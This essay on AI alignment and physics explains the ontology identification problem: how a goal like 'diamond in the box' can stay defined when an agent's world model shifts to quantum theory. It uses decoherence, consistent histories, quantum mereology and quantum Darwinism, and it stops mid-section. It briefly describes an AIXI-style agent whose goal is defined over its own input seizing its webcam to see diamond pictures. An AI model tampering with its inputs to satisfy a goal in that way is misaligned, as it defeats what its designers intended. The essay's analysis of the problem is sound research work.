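# What the physics of emergent classicality teaches about specifying goals over a world model

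## What is the problem of tying a goal to a world model that may change?

The ontology identification problem is how to give an artificial agent a goal that keeps referring to the same things in the world when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent here is a program that uses a world model to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action whose predicted result scores highest. The score comes from a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the model can describe. Computer scientists use "ontology" to mean the kinds of things and variables a model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology, for example, consists of squares and pieces.

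Programmers write a goal in the vocabulary of one model, and a capable agent may later replace that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) first stated the problem in these terms. Its example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is really a function of that movement. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and have no sharp boundaries, and the model may not refer to atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The goal is no longer well defined in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until something repairs the definition.

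Physicists have a similar problem. Quantum theory ought to cover tables, cats and measurement outcomes, but its basic vocabulary contains none of them. They are emergent objects, which exist as stable patterns in what the theory describes. Physicists have proposed several criteria for when such patterns exist. If one of those criteria picked out the same diamond before and after a change in the underlying physics, a goal defined through it might survive the change. That last step is an inference, because writers on artificial agents mostly cite quantum mechanics as an example of a theory that could break a goal, and physicists who study emergence have mostly been concerned with measurement and simulation.

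### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration is an imaginary machine that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for questions of AI safety, sets other difficulties aside by assuming that the machine has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor outside the world it acts on, and meets no other agents like itself. Diamond is the target because, unlike happiness, it looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

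The programmers may still not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom is an atom with six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something unknown. Even if the programmers knew all of physics, they might not know how to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, shows how bad this second difficulty can get. It weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions give rise to its sensory input. Only the output of each hypothesis, not its inner workings, has a fixed meaning, since the output must match the bits arriving from, say, a webcam. A successful hypothesis may well contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the planet, but there is no general rule for getting from its code to a count of diamonds. AIXI's goal can therefore only be about its own input, and an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds can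 get them by seizing control of the webcam. De Blanc also considers defining goals purely over percepts to avoid the problem, but finds this unsatisfactory. People who build agents care about changes in the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes.

Suppose the programmers fix the format of the model. Every hypothesis must describe a universe of classical atoms, each with an integer for its element and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts atoms of type 6 bonded to exactly four other atoms of type 6. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic and discusses what it would do in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. None of its hypotheses describes such a universe directly. The simplest one that still fits the experimental data describes a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also built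 from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

A line of algebra shows what has gone wrong. The agent ranks each action $a$ by its expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_h P(h)\,U(h,a),$$

where $h$ runs over the hypotheses, $P(h)$ is the probability of each and $U(h,a)$ is the diamond that would result. If $U$ has one constant value in all quantum universes, whatever the agent does, those universes add the same amount to every action's total and drop out of the comparison. They drop out equally if $P(h)=0$. An agent that cannot believe in quantum universes therefore behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to what happens in them. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made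 of fundamental carbon.

A person who wanted diamonds could easily keep that goal after learning that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that no candidate formula for it is known, although de Blanc had already tried an admittedly ad hoc method on small finite models. The step is not purely technical, because an agent that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, given that it forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The old definition does not settle this, because the old model could not express the difference. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind and lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of parts decides that question, whether or not they notice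 it.

People disagree about how seriously to take the physics version of the problem. A commenter on the Arbital entry calls it an artifact of the toy example, arguing that writing a model of the world into a machine and pointing at the diamonds in it is a dead end anyway. In the commenter's view, a realistic system would learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and could relearn it by the same mechanism after its model of physics changed.

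The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the mapping between an AI's model and a human's a core difficulty, but for reasons that have little to do with physics. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) treats a deep change in physics as a useful mental picture but an unlikely event. ARC worries more about "messy" mismatches, in which an AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may have no short explanation. Even Arbital expects an agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

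These objections count against the physics case as a forecast, but it is still a fairly good test case. Physicists have stated both the old and new theories in exact mathematics, and everybody agrees that diamonds still exist under quantum mechanics. A method that cannot recover that answer is unlikely to work when the mismatch between models is less clearly defined. Learning a concept from perception does not remove the problem either, because the concept still has to correspond to something in the new model.

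### Three ways a model can change

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that this single name may cover many problems of unequal difficulty, and separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes in the context of a goal. For a comparison with physics, it is more useful to ask how a change affects the model's predictions and the things it posits. The resulting three-way division is inferred from the literature and does not appear in this form in any of the works discussed here.

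A new fundamental theory may leave everyday predictions unchanged. Quantum mechanics replaced classical mechanics without altering what anyone should expect of a diamond in a box, and their disagreements show up mainly in laboratories. One might hope that a goal stated in the language of physics would be safe from such a change. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) argues that, of the goals anyone can program today, only those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy, are certain to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent.

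De Blanc's temperature goal is a counterexample, because it is about as physical as a goal can be and the change of theory still leaves it undefined. Tegmark writes that a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but he sets this difficulty aside with the words "quantum effects aside". In quantum theory, particles do not in general have a definite arrangement. At most, the guarantee covers goals stated in the quantities of the final theory, and nobody knows whether we have that theory.

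A model's internal variables can also change while all its predictions stay the same. A latent variable is one that is not observed directly but explains what is observed, and models with different latent variables can agree on every observation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this point to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They ask when a variable in one model must be recoverable from another, and answer with their notion of a natural latent. *AI in a vat* (2025) starts from the same point as it applies to designers. Someone building a simulated world to test an AI can choose among all the world models that the AI could not tell apart.

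Suppose one model stores the diamond's present position and another stores its starting position and every movement since. Both predict the same camera images. A goal written as a function of the variable "position" can't be applied directly to the second model, which has no such variable, although adding the movements to the starting position recovers it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a harder case, in which an AI forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about the spread of ideas and never refers to what any individual believes or wants.

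A goal can also refer to things that nobody observes. Tegmark imagines an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages churchgoing until it arrives at a complete scientific account of human beings, in which there are no souls. *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, makes the same point with someone who wants ghosts to be happy. It also gives an example involving something real, where someone hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago has lived happily since, but never finds out. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in human models, and that people care about the true values of those variables rather than their own estimates. A better model changes the estimate of the missing person's happiness without changing the goal, but it removes ghosts altogether, so the goal of making them happy can't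 be translated into the new model.

Quantum theory combines all three changes. It is a new fundamental theory, and physicists can write it in different forms that make identical predictions. In the Schrödinger picture the state changes with time and the measurable quantities stay fixed, while in the Heisenberg picture the reverse is true. On some interpretations, the theory also implies that a great many things exist that no one will ever see.

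### Quantum states in one example

Take a single carbon atom in a container with two halves. Write $|L\rangle$ for the state in which the atom is certainly in the left half and $|R\rangle$ for the state in which it is certainly in the right half. Quantum theory also allows superpositions, which are weighted sums of the two:

$$|\psi\rangle=a|L\rangle+b|R\rangle,\qquad |a|^2+|b|^2=1.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$, called amplitudes, are complex numbers. Under the Born rule, someone who looks for the atom finds it in the left half with probability $|a|^2$ and in the right half with probability $|b|^2$.

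With equal weights the state is $(|L\rangle+e^{i\varphi}|R\rangle)/\sqrt2$, where the angle $\varphi$ is the relative phase. The atom is equally likely to be found in either place, whatever the value of $\varphi$. But the phase does affect experiments that bring the two alternatives back together, and this effect is called interference. For example, if an experiment tests for the state $|+\rangle=(|L\rangle+|R\rangle)/\sqrt2$, the Born rule gives a positive result with probability $(1+\cos\varphi)/2$, which is 1 at $\varphi=0$ and 0 at $\varphi=\pi$.

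A density matrix collects everything that measurements on a system can reveal. For this atom it is

$$\rho=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&e^{-i\varphi}\\ e^{i\varphi}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the probabilities of left and right, and the off-diagonal entries contain the phase. A state is pure if a single vector, such as $|\psi\rangle$, can describe it. If a machine instead tosses a fair coin to choose which half to put the atom in and hides the result, no single vector can describe the state, and it is called mixed. Its off-diagonal entries are zero, and the test for $|+\rangle$ succeeds half the time whatever anyone does to the phase.

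Now let a photon scatter off the atom in superposition. It starts in the state $|e_0\rangle$ and ends in $|e_L\rangle$ if the atom is on the left, or in $|e_R\rangle$ if the atom is on the right. Quantum evolution is linear, so a superposition goes in and a superposition comes out:

$$\frac{|L\rangle+e^{i\varphi}|R\rangle}{\sqrt2}\,|e_0\rangle\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{|L\rangle|e_L\rangle+e^{i\varphi}|R\rangle|e_R\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

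Unless the photon's two final states are the same, the atom and photon are now entangled. The pair has a pure state, but neither the atom nor the photon has one on its own. To describe the atom alone, one averages over the photon, which multiplies the off-diagonal entries of $\rho$ by the overlap $r=\langle e_R|e_L\rangle$ or its complex conjugate. For real $r$, the test for $|+\rangle$ then succeeds with probability $(1+r\cos\varphi)/2$. If the photon's two states are perfectly distinguishable, $r$ is zero and the atom's density matrix is the same as after the coin toss. The phase is still in the pair's joint state, but only an experiment on the atom and photon together can detect it. Decoherence is this loss of observable interference between alternatives when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings.

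If a diamond replaces the atom, and air, light and walls replace the photon, the two terms of the sum become branches, which are components of a quantum state that behave almost classically and no longer interfere noticeably with each other. The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, and is its probability under the Born rule. Each branch here has weight one half. The main interpretations of quantum theory differ on what branches are. Many-worlds theorists hold that all of them are real, collapse theorists that all but one disappear, and followers of de Broglie and Bohm that the actual particles occupy only one. We can state most of the criteria for finding branches without settling this, because the criteria concern the structure of the quantum state and what measurements on it could reveal.

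### A wavefunction without labels

The example came with its labels attached. It began with an atom, a photon and two halves of a container, and a bare quantum state supplies none of these. Even the split into "left" and "right" was a choice. Set $\varphi=0$ and $r=0$, and define $|-\rangle=(|L\rangle-|R\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $|e_\pm\rangle=(|e_L\rangle\pm|e_R\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$\frac{|L\rangle|e_L\rangle+|R\rangle|e_R\rangle}{\sqrt2}=\frac{|+\rangle|e_+\rangle+|-\rangle|e_-\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

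Both sides are the same vector. Each term has an atom in a definite place in one form and an atom spread over both halves in the other. The mathematics of the state alone gives no reason to prefer either form.

In *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, the physicist Jess Riedel (2025) turns this into a programming challenge. The programmer is given the complete wavefunction of a large collection of atoms, which is their joint quantum state. It treats every atom alike, and nobody has told the programmer which atoms are in the air and which belong to a coffee cup, or even that there is a cup. The challenge is to write a Python script that takes this wavefunction as input and returns the set of branches. The problem is, if anything, harder for a diamond. Swapping two carbon-12 nuclei leaves the quantum state unchanged, so the programmer cannot even keep a numbered list of the atoms that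 make up the stone.

Riedel begins with physicists' standard account of how branches arise, which divides the world into a macroscopic system and its environment. Chaotic motion can spread the system into a superposition of visibly different states, in some cases within seconds or minutes, and the environment decoheres them. The full state becomes a sum of orthogonal components, $\psi(t)=\sum_i\psi_i(t)$, and in each one the system has nearly definite positions and momenta.

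But a person has to make the division first, and no fixed division lasts. Cups and diamonds form and break up, and the variables worth tracking change with conditions. More flexible formalisms can follow such shifts, but they have no systematic rule for choosing the variables or the amount of detail, so an expert must decide case by case. This is merely untidy for a physicist, but an agent that has to locate its goal in a new model without help would lack the expert's judgment.

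Riedel lists the properties that branches produced by a successful script should have. They should form a tree, with each later branch descending from a single earlier one, at least until the system reaches thermal equilibrium. They should have nearly definite values for everyday macroscopic quantities. For any feasible measurement, the average over the whole state should equal the average over the branches, weighted by the Born rule. Each branch should contain only limited entanglement, which would also mean that simulating it on an ordinary computer takes far less computation. No existing definition is known to meet all of these requirements. Riedel thinks that even a complete definition would leave some of the mystery of quantum measurement unresolved, but physicists would no longer have to rely on intuition to say which part of the world is the measuring device.

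### The diamond in the box

An agent whose goal is that the diamond is in the box is enough to test the physicists' criteria, and its goal is smaller than the maximizer's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses a similar example, in which an AI guards a diamond with cameras that a thief might tamper with and is asked, "Is the diamond in the room?" In both examples, what matters is the diamond itself, not its image. A diamond in a sealed box that no one will ever open therefore satisfies the agent's goal, while a perfect forgery on the screen does not.

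In a classical model the goal is a function $g$ that returns 1 for every arrangement of atoms with the diamond inside the box and 0 for every other. In a quantum model the natural replacement is

$$EU=\sum_i|\psi_i|^2\,g(\psi_i),$$

where $|\psi_i|^2$ is the weight of branch $i$. The formula needs a rule that divides the state into branches and a rule that reads a yes or a no off each of them. The script in Riedel's challenge would provide the division into branches. Finding the diamond within a branch is a further task, much closer to the one that defeated AIXI-atomic, and the physics of branches does not automatically solve it.

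The example is deliberately favorable. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, so a few atoms of carbon-14 make no difference to the answer, and neither does the stone's exact position, unless it is balanced on the rim. Light bouncing off the stone carries information about its position in every direction. Few facts about the world are more likely to survive a change in physics, so a criterion that fails for this one will not be adequate for goals about people.

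## How does decoherence select the variables of the everyday world?

When a photon scatters off a carbon atom in a superposition of two positions, it weakens the interference between them. Enormous numbers of photons and air molecules hit a diamond in a lit room, and their effects multiply. Interference between "in the box" and "out of the box" therefore disappears almost at once, while a diamond that is in the box stays there. This difference is central to the standard explanation of why people find objects in places and never in superpositions of places.

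### Many weak records

Suppose that $N$ particles scatter off the atom one after another, and that particle $k$ ends in the state $|e_L^{(k)}\rangle$ if the atom is on the left and $|e_R^{(k)}\rangle$ if it is on the right. The joint state becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(|L\rangle\,|e_L^{(1)}\rangle\cdots|e_L^{(N)}\rangle+e^{i\varphi}|R\rangle\,|e_R^{(1)}\rangle\cdots|e_R^{(N)}\rangle\Big).$$

Averaging over all the particles leaves the atom with the density matrix

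$$\rho=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&e^{-i\varphi}R_N\\ e^{i\varphi}R_N^{*}&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_N=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\langle e_R^{(k)}|e_L^{(k)}\rangle.$$

The suppression factor $R_N$ is the product of one overlap per particle. If every overlap is 0.9, even the best possible measurement on a single particle would distinguish left from right correctly only about 72 percent of the time. But for a hundred particles, $R_N$ is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. With $\varphi=0$, the atom passes the test for $|+\rangle$ with probability 0.95 after one particle and 0.50001 after a hundred. An experimenter would need more than a billion runs to distinguish 0.50001 from the 0.5 of a coin toss.

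As with a single photon, the superposition survives in the joint state of the atom and its surroundings. Knott (2018) points out in *Decoherence, quantum Darwinism, and the generic emergence of our objective classical reality* that an experimenter who could control the surroundings well enough to erase their record of the atom would see the interference return.

*Decoherence and definite outcomes* (2012) derives a decoherence time for a body hit by particles whose wavelength is short compared with the distance between the two positions. This time is inversely proportional to the particles' density, their speed and the target area the body presents to them. The particles' mass does not appear in the formula, so very light particles can destroy interference while taking hardly any energy from the body. This is why a diamond can decohere in sunlight without visibly moving.

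### How fast it happens

The best-known estimate for a heavy body comes from talks that the physicist Wojciech Zurek gave in 1984 and wrote up as *Reduction of the Wavepacket*. The model puts the body in a bath of harmonic oscillators, simple vibrating systems that stand in for warm surroundings. Two parts of a superposition a distance $\Delta x$ apart lose their coherence in a time

$$\tau_D\approx\tau_R\left(\frac{\lambda}{\Delta x}\right)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\hbar}{\sqrt{2mk_BT}}.$$

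Here $\tau_R$ is the relaxation time, the time friction with the bath takes to slow the body down, and $\lambda$ is a quantum length scale that shrinks as the mass $m$ and temperature $T$ rise. For one gram at 300 kelvins and a separation of one centimeter, $\tau_D/\tau_R$ is about $10^{-40}$. Zurek's *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical* points out that even if relaxation took $10^{17}$ seconds, roughly the age of the universe, coherence would last only $10^{-23}$ seconds. A one-carat diamond weighs a fifth of a gram, so its ratio is five times larger, which is still tiny.

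In a later review, *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, Zurek cautions against taking the $10^{-23}$ seconds literally, because the assumptions behind the formula often fail and the rate may stop growing at large separations. Lectures by Juan Pablo Paz and Zurek, *Environment-Induced Decoherence and the Transition From Quantum to Classical*, point out that decoherence cannot happen faster than the environment's fastest response. The qualitative conclusion does not depend on these details, because it would hold even if the estimate were off by many orders of magnitude.

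Size alone does not make a body classical, however. A Weber bar, a gravitational-wave detector, may weigh a ton, yet physicists have to treat a very cold one as a quantum oscillator because the displacements that matter are only about $10^{-17}$ centimeters. Experiments have also tracked the loss of coherence as it happens. In 1996, Michel Brune, Serge Haroche and colleagues did this with superpositions of microwave fields in a cavity, and according to Zurek, their results confirmed the basic theory.

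### Pointer states

The calculation treated left and right as special from the start. The reason lies in the forces. Interactions between particles depend on the distance between them, so a passing photon responds to where the atom is and not to the phase between two places. In general, if the interaction with the environment dominates, the environment selects an observable $\Lambda$ that commutes with the interaction part of the Hamiltonian, the operator that generates the system's motion:

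$$[\Lambda,H_{\text{int}}]=0.$$

The interaction then does not change the value of $\Lambda$. States with a definite value of $\Lambda$ are pointer states, which are the states that the surroundings disturb least.

A second photon also settles the ambiguity in the earlier example, where one vector could describe either an atom with a definite place or an atom spread over both halves. Let the second photon end in $|f_L\rangle$ or $|f_R\rangle$. Rewriting the state in terms of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ now gives

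$$\tfrac12\Big[|+\rangle\big(|e_L\rangle|f_L\rangle+|e_R\rangle|f_R\rangle\big)+|-\rangle\big(|e_L\rangle|f_L\rangle-|e_R\rangle|f_R\rangle\big)\Big].$$

In each term the two photons are entangled with each other, so neither has a state of its own. Only the left–right form gives all three particles definite states.

Zurek (2014), in *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps*, gives a short argument for why the surviving states form a menu of mutually exclusive options. Suppose the environment can record two states $|u\rangle$ and $|v\rangle$ without changing them, and that its records are $|A_u\rangle$ and $|A_v\rangle$. Quantum evolution preserves overlaps, so

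$$\langle u|v\rangle=\langle u|v\rangle\langle A_u|A_v\rangle.$$

Either the two records are identical, in which case the environment has learned nothing, or $\langle u|v\rangle=0$.

When a body's own motion matters as much as its surroundings, the commutation rule is not enough, so Zurek proposed the predictability sieve. One lets each pure state of the system evolve in contact with the environment for a time $t$, then calculates the entropy $-\mathrm{Tr}(\rho\log\rho)$ of the result, which is zero for a pure state and grows as the system becomes entangled. The pointer states are those with the least entropy, provided that they stand out from the average and that the list does not depend much on the choice of $t$. The purity $\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho^2$ is an alternative measure that is easier to calculate. In the example of the atom, $|L\rangle$ keeps a purity of 1, while the purity of $|+\rangle$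 drops to $(1+|R_N|^2)/2$, which is practically one half after a hundred photons.

For a weakly damped oscillator, the sieve selects wave packets with nearly definite position and momentum, the closest thing in quantum theory to a classical particle. If the system's internal energy dominates, it can select states of definite energy. Which variables count as classical therefore depends on the environment and how strongly it acts on the system.

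### Goals that refer to more than one moment

If the agent's goal concerns the diamond at a single moment, the function $g$ becomes a projection operator $P_{\text{in}}$, which keeps the part of the state with the diamond in the box and removes the rest. Its expected value is $\mathrm{Tr}(P_{\text{in}}\rho)$, whether or not anything has decohered. Decoherence is essential for a goal such as keeping the diamond in the box all night, because quantum theory does not assign probabilities to every sequence of events.

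Robert Griffiths, Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed the consistent histories formalism, also called decoherent histories, to say which sequences do have probabilities. A set of histories lists several times and, for each, a complete menu of mutually exclusive alternatives. Each alternative has its own projection operator, and a history $\alpha$ selects one operator per time. The set is consistent if

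$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_\alpha\,\rho\,C_\beta^\dagger\big)=0\quad\text{for }\alpha\neq\beta,\qquad C_\alpha=P_n^{\alpha_n}\cdots P_1^{\alpha_1}.$$

The same expression with $\alpha=\beta$ gives the probability of the history.

The atom shows why the condition is needed. Start it in $|+\rangle$, ask whether it is on the left or the right, and then ask whether it passes the test for $|+\rangle$. The formula gives "left, then pass" a value of 1/4 and "right, then pass" another 1/4, for a total of 1/2. Yet an atom that nothing has disturbed is certain to pass. The two numbers cannot be probabilities, because they do not add up to the right total. If photons scatter off the atom in between, the interference term between the two histories is $R_N/4$ for real $R_N$, and the chance of passing is

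$$\frac14+\frac14+2\cdot\frac{R_N}{4}=\frac{1+R_N}{2}.$$

After a hundred photons the interference term is below $10^{-5}$, and left and right behave like ordinary alternatives.

### Too many consistent sets

The consistent histories formalism needs only a list of projection operators, with no mention of an environment. This might help an agent orient itself in a new model if consistency were not so easy to achieve. In *Properties of Consistent Histories*, Dowker and Kent compared the number of parameters that specify a set of histories with the number of equations that consistency imposes. The parameters far outnumber the equations, so any realistic situation has a huge continuous family of consistent sets, most of which have very little to do with the world we observe.

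A consistent set also doesn't have to stay classical. Dowker and Kent proved that if a set describes familiar variables up to the present and leaves anything about the future unpredictable, it has infinitely many consistent continuations, almost all of which abandon those variables. The continuations are different lists of questions one could ask about the same quantum state, so the result doesn't imply that objects such as diamonds will physically change. But many pairs of these lists are incompatible, meaning that no single consistent set contains both.

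This has odd consequences for everyday inference. In their simplest model, a two-state pointer measures a two-state particle. Someone who sees the pointer in a certain position cannot conclude from consistency alone that it was there a moment earlier or will be there a moment later, because some consistent extensions of the description rule the inference out. They found one class of exceptions, in which an object is seen in the same place at two times and the dynamics in between are simple. If a tree stands in the forest at dusk and again at dawn, the formalism does imply that it stood there overnight. The agent can draw the same conclusion about a diamond that it sees in the box at both times, but cannot extend it to the following morning.

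Dowker and Kent's *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* concludes that quantum mechanics needs an additional principle to select one consistent set of histories. Gell-Mann and Hartle argue that creatures like us will naturally perceive a world that stays classical, because classical variables best describe our own evolution. Dowker and Kent reply that this argument depends on a theory of experience that nobody has. Kent's *Quasiclassical Dynamics in a Closed Quantum System* adds that even if we assume the world stays classical, many sets still qualify, and the formalism has no probability measure over sets for weighing their predictions.

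Griffiths thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding. In *A Consistent Quantum Ontology* (2011) he argues that "quasiclassical" refers to a kind of description, not a property of the world. Physicists may use a classical description as long as it stays consistent, and there would be a serious problem only if no such description could cover the time from the big bang to the distant future. *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017) grants that this kind of answer does not supply the principle Dowker and Kent wanted, and suggests that any approach to quantum theory would face the same multiplicity.

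Griffiths's reply works well for a physicist, who knows which question to ask. It also solves part of the agent's problem, because a goal is a choice of question. A history has the same probability in every consistent set that contains it, since the formula uses only that history's own operators. An agent that knew $P_{\text{in}}$ could therefore ignore the sets that do not describe the box. But the agent must first find $P_{\text{in}}$ in a model that has no entry for boxes. Consistency is nearly useless for this, because operators with no everyday meaning pass the test just as easily.

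### Where does the split come from?

Decoherence by an environment narrows the choice of variables much further than consistency does, but someone has to specify the environment. Even Zurek says that defining a "system" is a problem that still needs new ideas.

Mathematically, the split is a factorization of the space $\mathcal H$ of all possible states into a tensor product, $\mathcal H=\mathcal H_S\otimes\mathcal H_E$, with one factor for the system and one for the environment. There are infinitely many ways to do this. A hydrogen atom, for example, divides into an electron and a proton, or equally well into the motion of the atom as a whole and the relative motion of its two particles. A state with no entanglement between the parts in one division will usually have some in another. Since decoherence results from entanglement between the system and the environment, the choice of factorization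 affects what decoheres.

Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, tried to derive the split from the Hamiltonian. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. They look for a factorization in which pointer states stay nearly unentangled with the environment and pointer observables follow predictable paths. Their algorithm tries one factorization after another and scores each as follows:

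1. Find the product observable that comes closest to commuting with the interaction.
2. Build states of the system that are sharply peaked around each value of this observable, with an unentangled environment.
3. Calculate how fast each state becomes entangled with the environment, and how fast it spreads over other values of the observable. An entropy measures each effect.
4. Take the larger of the two rates and average it over the states.

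The method selects the factorization with the lowest score. Carroll and Singh tested it on two identical oscillators coupled through their positions. They began with the usual division into two oscillators, scrambled it with random transformations and found that the original division had the lowest score. This shows that the method can pick out the right division in a simple case, but the search started from that division. Most Hamiltonians have no classical-looking factorization.

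The method also requires the sizes of the two factors in advance, and Carroll and Singh are unsure whether it is feasible in practice. Searching a space of dimension $D$ involves $D^2-1$ parameters, or about $10^{60}$ for a hundred two-state particles, where $D=2^{100}$. Others have since looked for better criteria. Paolo Zanardi and colleagues proposed minimal scrambling of information in 2024, and *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) starts from the list of possible energies.

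### Why the split cannot come from nowhere

Cristi Stoica argues that no method of this kind can succeed if its only inputs are the Hamiltonian and the quantum state. His 2021 paper, *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, disputes the thesis, defended by Sean Carroll, that space, particles and subsystems all follow uniquely from those two inputs.

The argument is easiest to see when applied to the diamond. Imagine a recipe $g(H,|\psi\rangle)$ that takes a Hamiltonian and a state, without any labels, and reports whether the diamond is in the box. Since it has no labels to rely on, it must give the same answer when one unitary operator $U$ (a transformation that preserves all overlaps) acts on both inputs. Now choose $U=e^{-iHt/\hbar}$, the operator that moves the state forward by a time $t$. It commutes with $H$, so

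$$g\big(H,|\psi(t)\rangle\big)=g\big(UHU^{-1},U|\psi(0)\rangle\big)=g\big(H,|\psi(0)\rangle\big).$$

The recipe's answer can never change, so if a thief took the stone from the box, the answer would be wrong either before the theft or after it.

Stoica's theorem covers any structure that such a recipe might produce, including factorizations, pointer bases and three-dimensional space. A structure that distinguishes physically different states is never unique, because every transformation that commutes with the Hamiltonian turns it into another equally good one. For example, Carroll and Singh's score depends only on the Hamiltonian, so the ordinary division of the world gets the same score as that division carried forward by an hour. An agent that picked the wrong one would mistake the stone's position an hour from now for its present position.

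Jordan Cotler, Geoffrey Penington and Daniel Ranard found earlier that a factorization in which interactions are local is almost always unique. But Stoica argues in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) that the energies still do not uniquely determine the building blocks of space. Even a known factorization would not be enough, because the theory must also specify what some of the observables mean.

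The dispute continued in 2025, when Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio explicitly constructed a unique factorization as a counterexample. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that they obtain uniqueness by fixing infinitely many numbers that describe entanglement. Stoica compares this to entering the electron's mass by hand and then claiming that it emerged. The numbers describing entanglement must either change with time in a prearranged way or be tied to one special moment. Otherwise, the construction implies that entanglement never changes, which experiments contradict.

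Stoica's theorem looks sound, but it has limited relevance to specifying goals. It rules out recovering a goal from the quantum state and its dynamics alone, and an agent's model rarely contains so little. Riedel's programmer, for example, receives a wavefunction of atoms with positions, and an agent with a webcam has at least some variables tied to its input. The theorem doesn't apply to models with labels like these.

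### Objects that come and go

A fixed split would cause trouble even if someone supplied it, because the factor of $\mathcal H$ that represents the diamond today would have to represent the same degrees of freedom before the stone formed and after it burned. Riedel suggests treating objects as a special case of hydrodynamic variables, which are local averages of exactly or approximately conserved quantities, such as momentum or the number of particles of each species. These variables belong to regions of space, so they remain defined when an object breaks up. For the diamond, a natural candidate is the number of carbon nuclei inside the box, but the goal would also have to refer to density or chemical bonds, because that number stays the same if the diamond burns in a sealed box.

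The consistent histories formalism can describe how such variables decohere without a permanent split between system and environment, but an expert still has to choose the variables and the level of detail. According to Riedel, that choice matters most in an isolated system approaching thermal equilibrium, where more detailed histories begin to interfere sooner.

Suppose, then, that the programmers tell the agent which region is the box and which atoms make up the stone. A goal can safely refer to positions a millimeter apart, since Zurek's formula puts the ratio of decoherence time to relaxation time near $10^{-38}$ for a one-carat diamond at room temperature. "In the box at noon and in the box at midnight" then has an ordinary probability, whereas a goal that depended on the phase between "in" and "out" would be unusable as soon as light reached the stone. But the same calculation works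 for half the stone, or for the stone together with a piece of the lid. Their positions decohere just as quickly, so decoherence does not identify the diamond as the object the programmers meant.

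## Do redundant records fix a single set of macroscopic facts?

Light that bounces off a diamond decoheres it and carries away information about its position. Two people on opposite sides of a room catch different photons but agree about where the diamond is. In quantum Darwinism, which Zurek and colleagues developed from decoherence theory, this kind of agreement is the mark of an objective fact, and a fact is objective when the surroundings contain many records of it.

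In *Environment as a Witness*, Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek call a property objective if many observers can learn it at the same time, without first knowing anything about the system or agreeing on what to measure. Direct measurements usually don't meet this standard. Someone who tests the atom for $|+\rangle$ leaves it spread over both halves of the container, so whatever an earlier observer learned about its position is out of date. Observers who measure separate photons can't spoil each other's results in this way.

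### Counting the copies

Physicists measure how much a fragment $F$ of the surroundings reveals about a system $S$ by the mutual information

$$I(S\!:\!F)=H_S+H_F-H_{SF},$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the predictability sieve, here in bits. Suppose that $N$ photons have scattered off the atom and that each one distinguishes left from right perfectly. The result is a copy state:

$$\frac{|L\rangle|e_L\rangle\cdots|e_L\rangle+|R\rangle|e_R\rangle\cdots|e_R\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

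A fragment that leaves out at least one photon has 1 bit of mutual information with the atom, whether it contains one photon or all but one. The atom alone is an even mixture of left and right, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the fragment alone also has an entropy of 1 bit. Together they are an even mixture of "all left" and "all right", because leaving out a photon removes the phase, so their joint entropy is 1 bit too and their mutual information is $1+1-1=1$ bit. But the atom and all $N$ photons together are in a pure state, which has zero entropy, so the mutual information between the atom and all the photons is $1+1-0=2$ bits. The second bit reflects correlations that involve the phase, which can't be detected without measuring every photon.

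With weaker records, the curve rises to the same level more gradually. If each photon's two final states have an overlap of 0.9, as in the earlier example, a hundred photons give these values:

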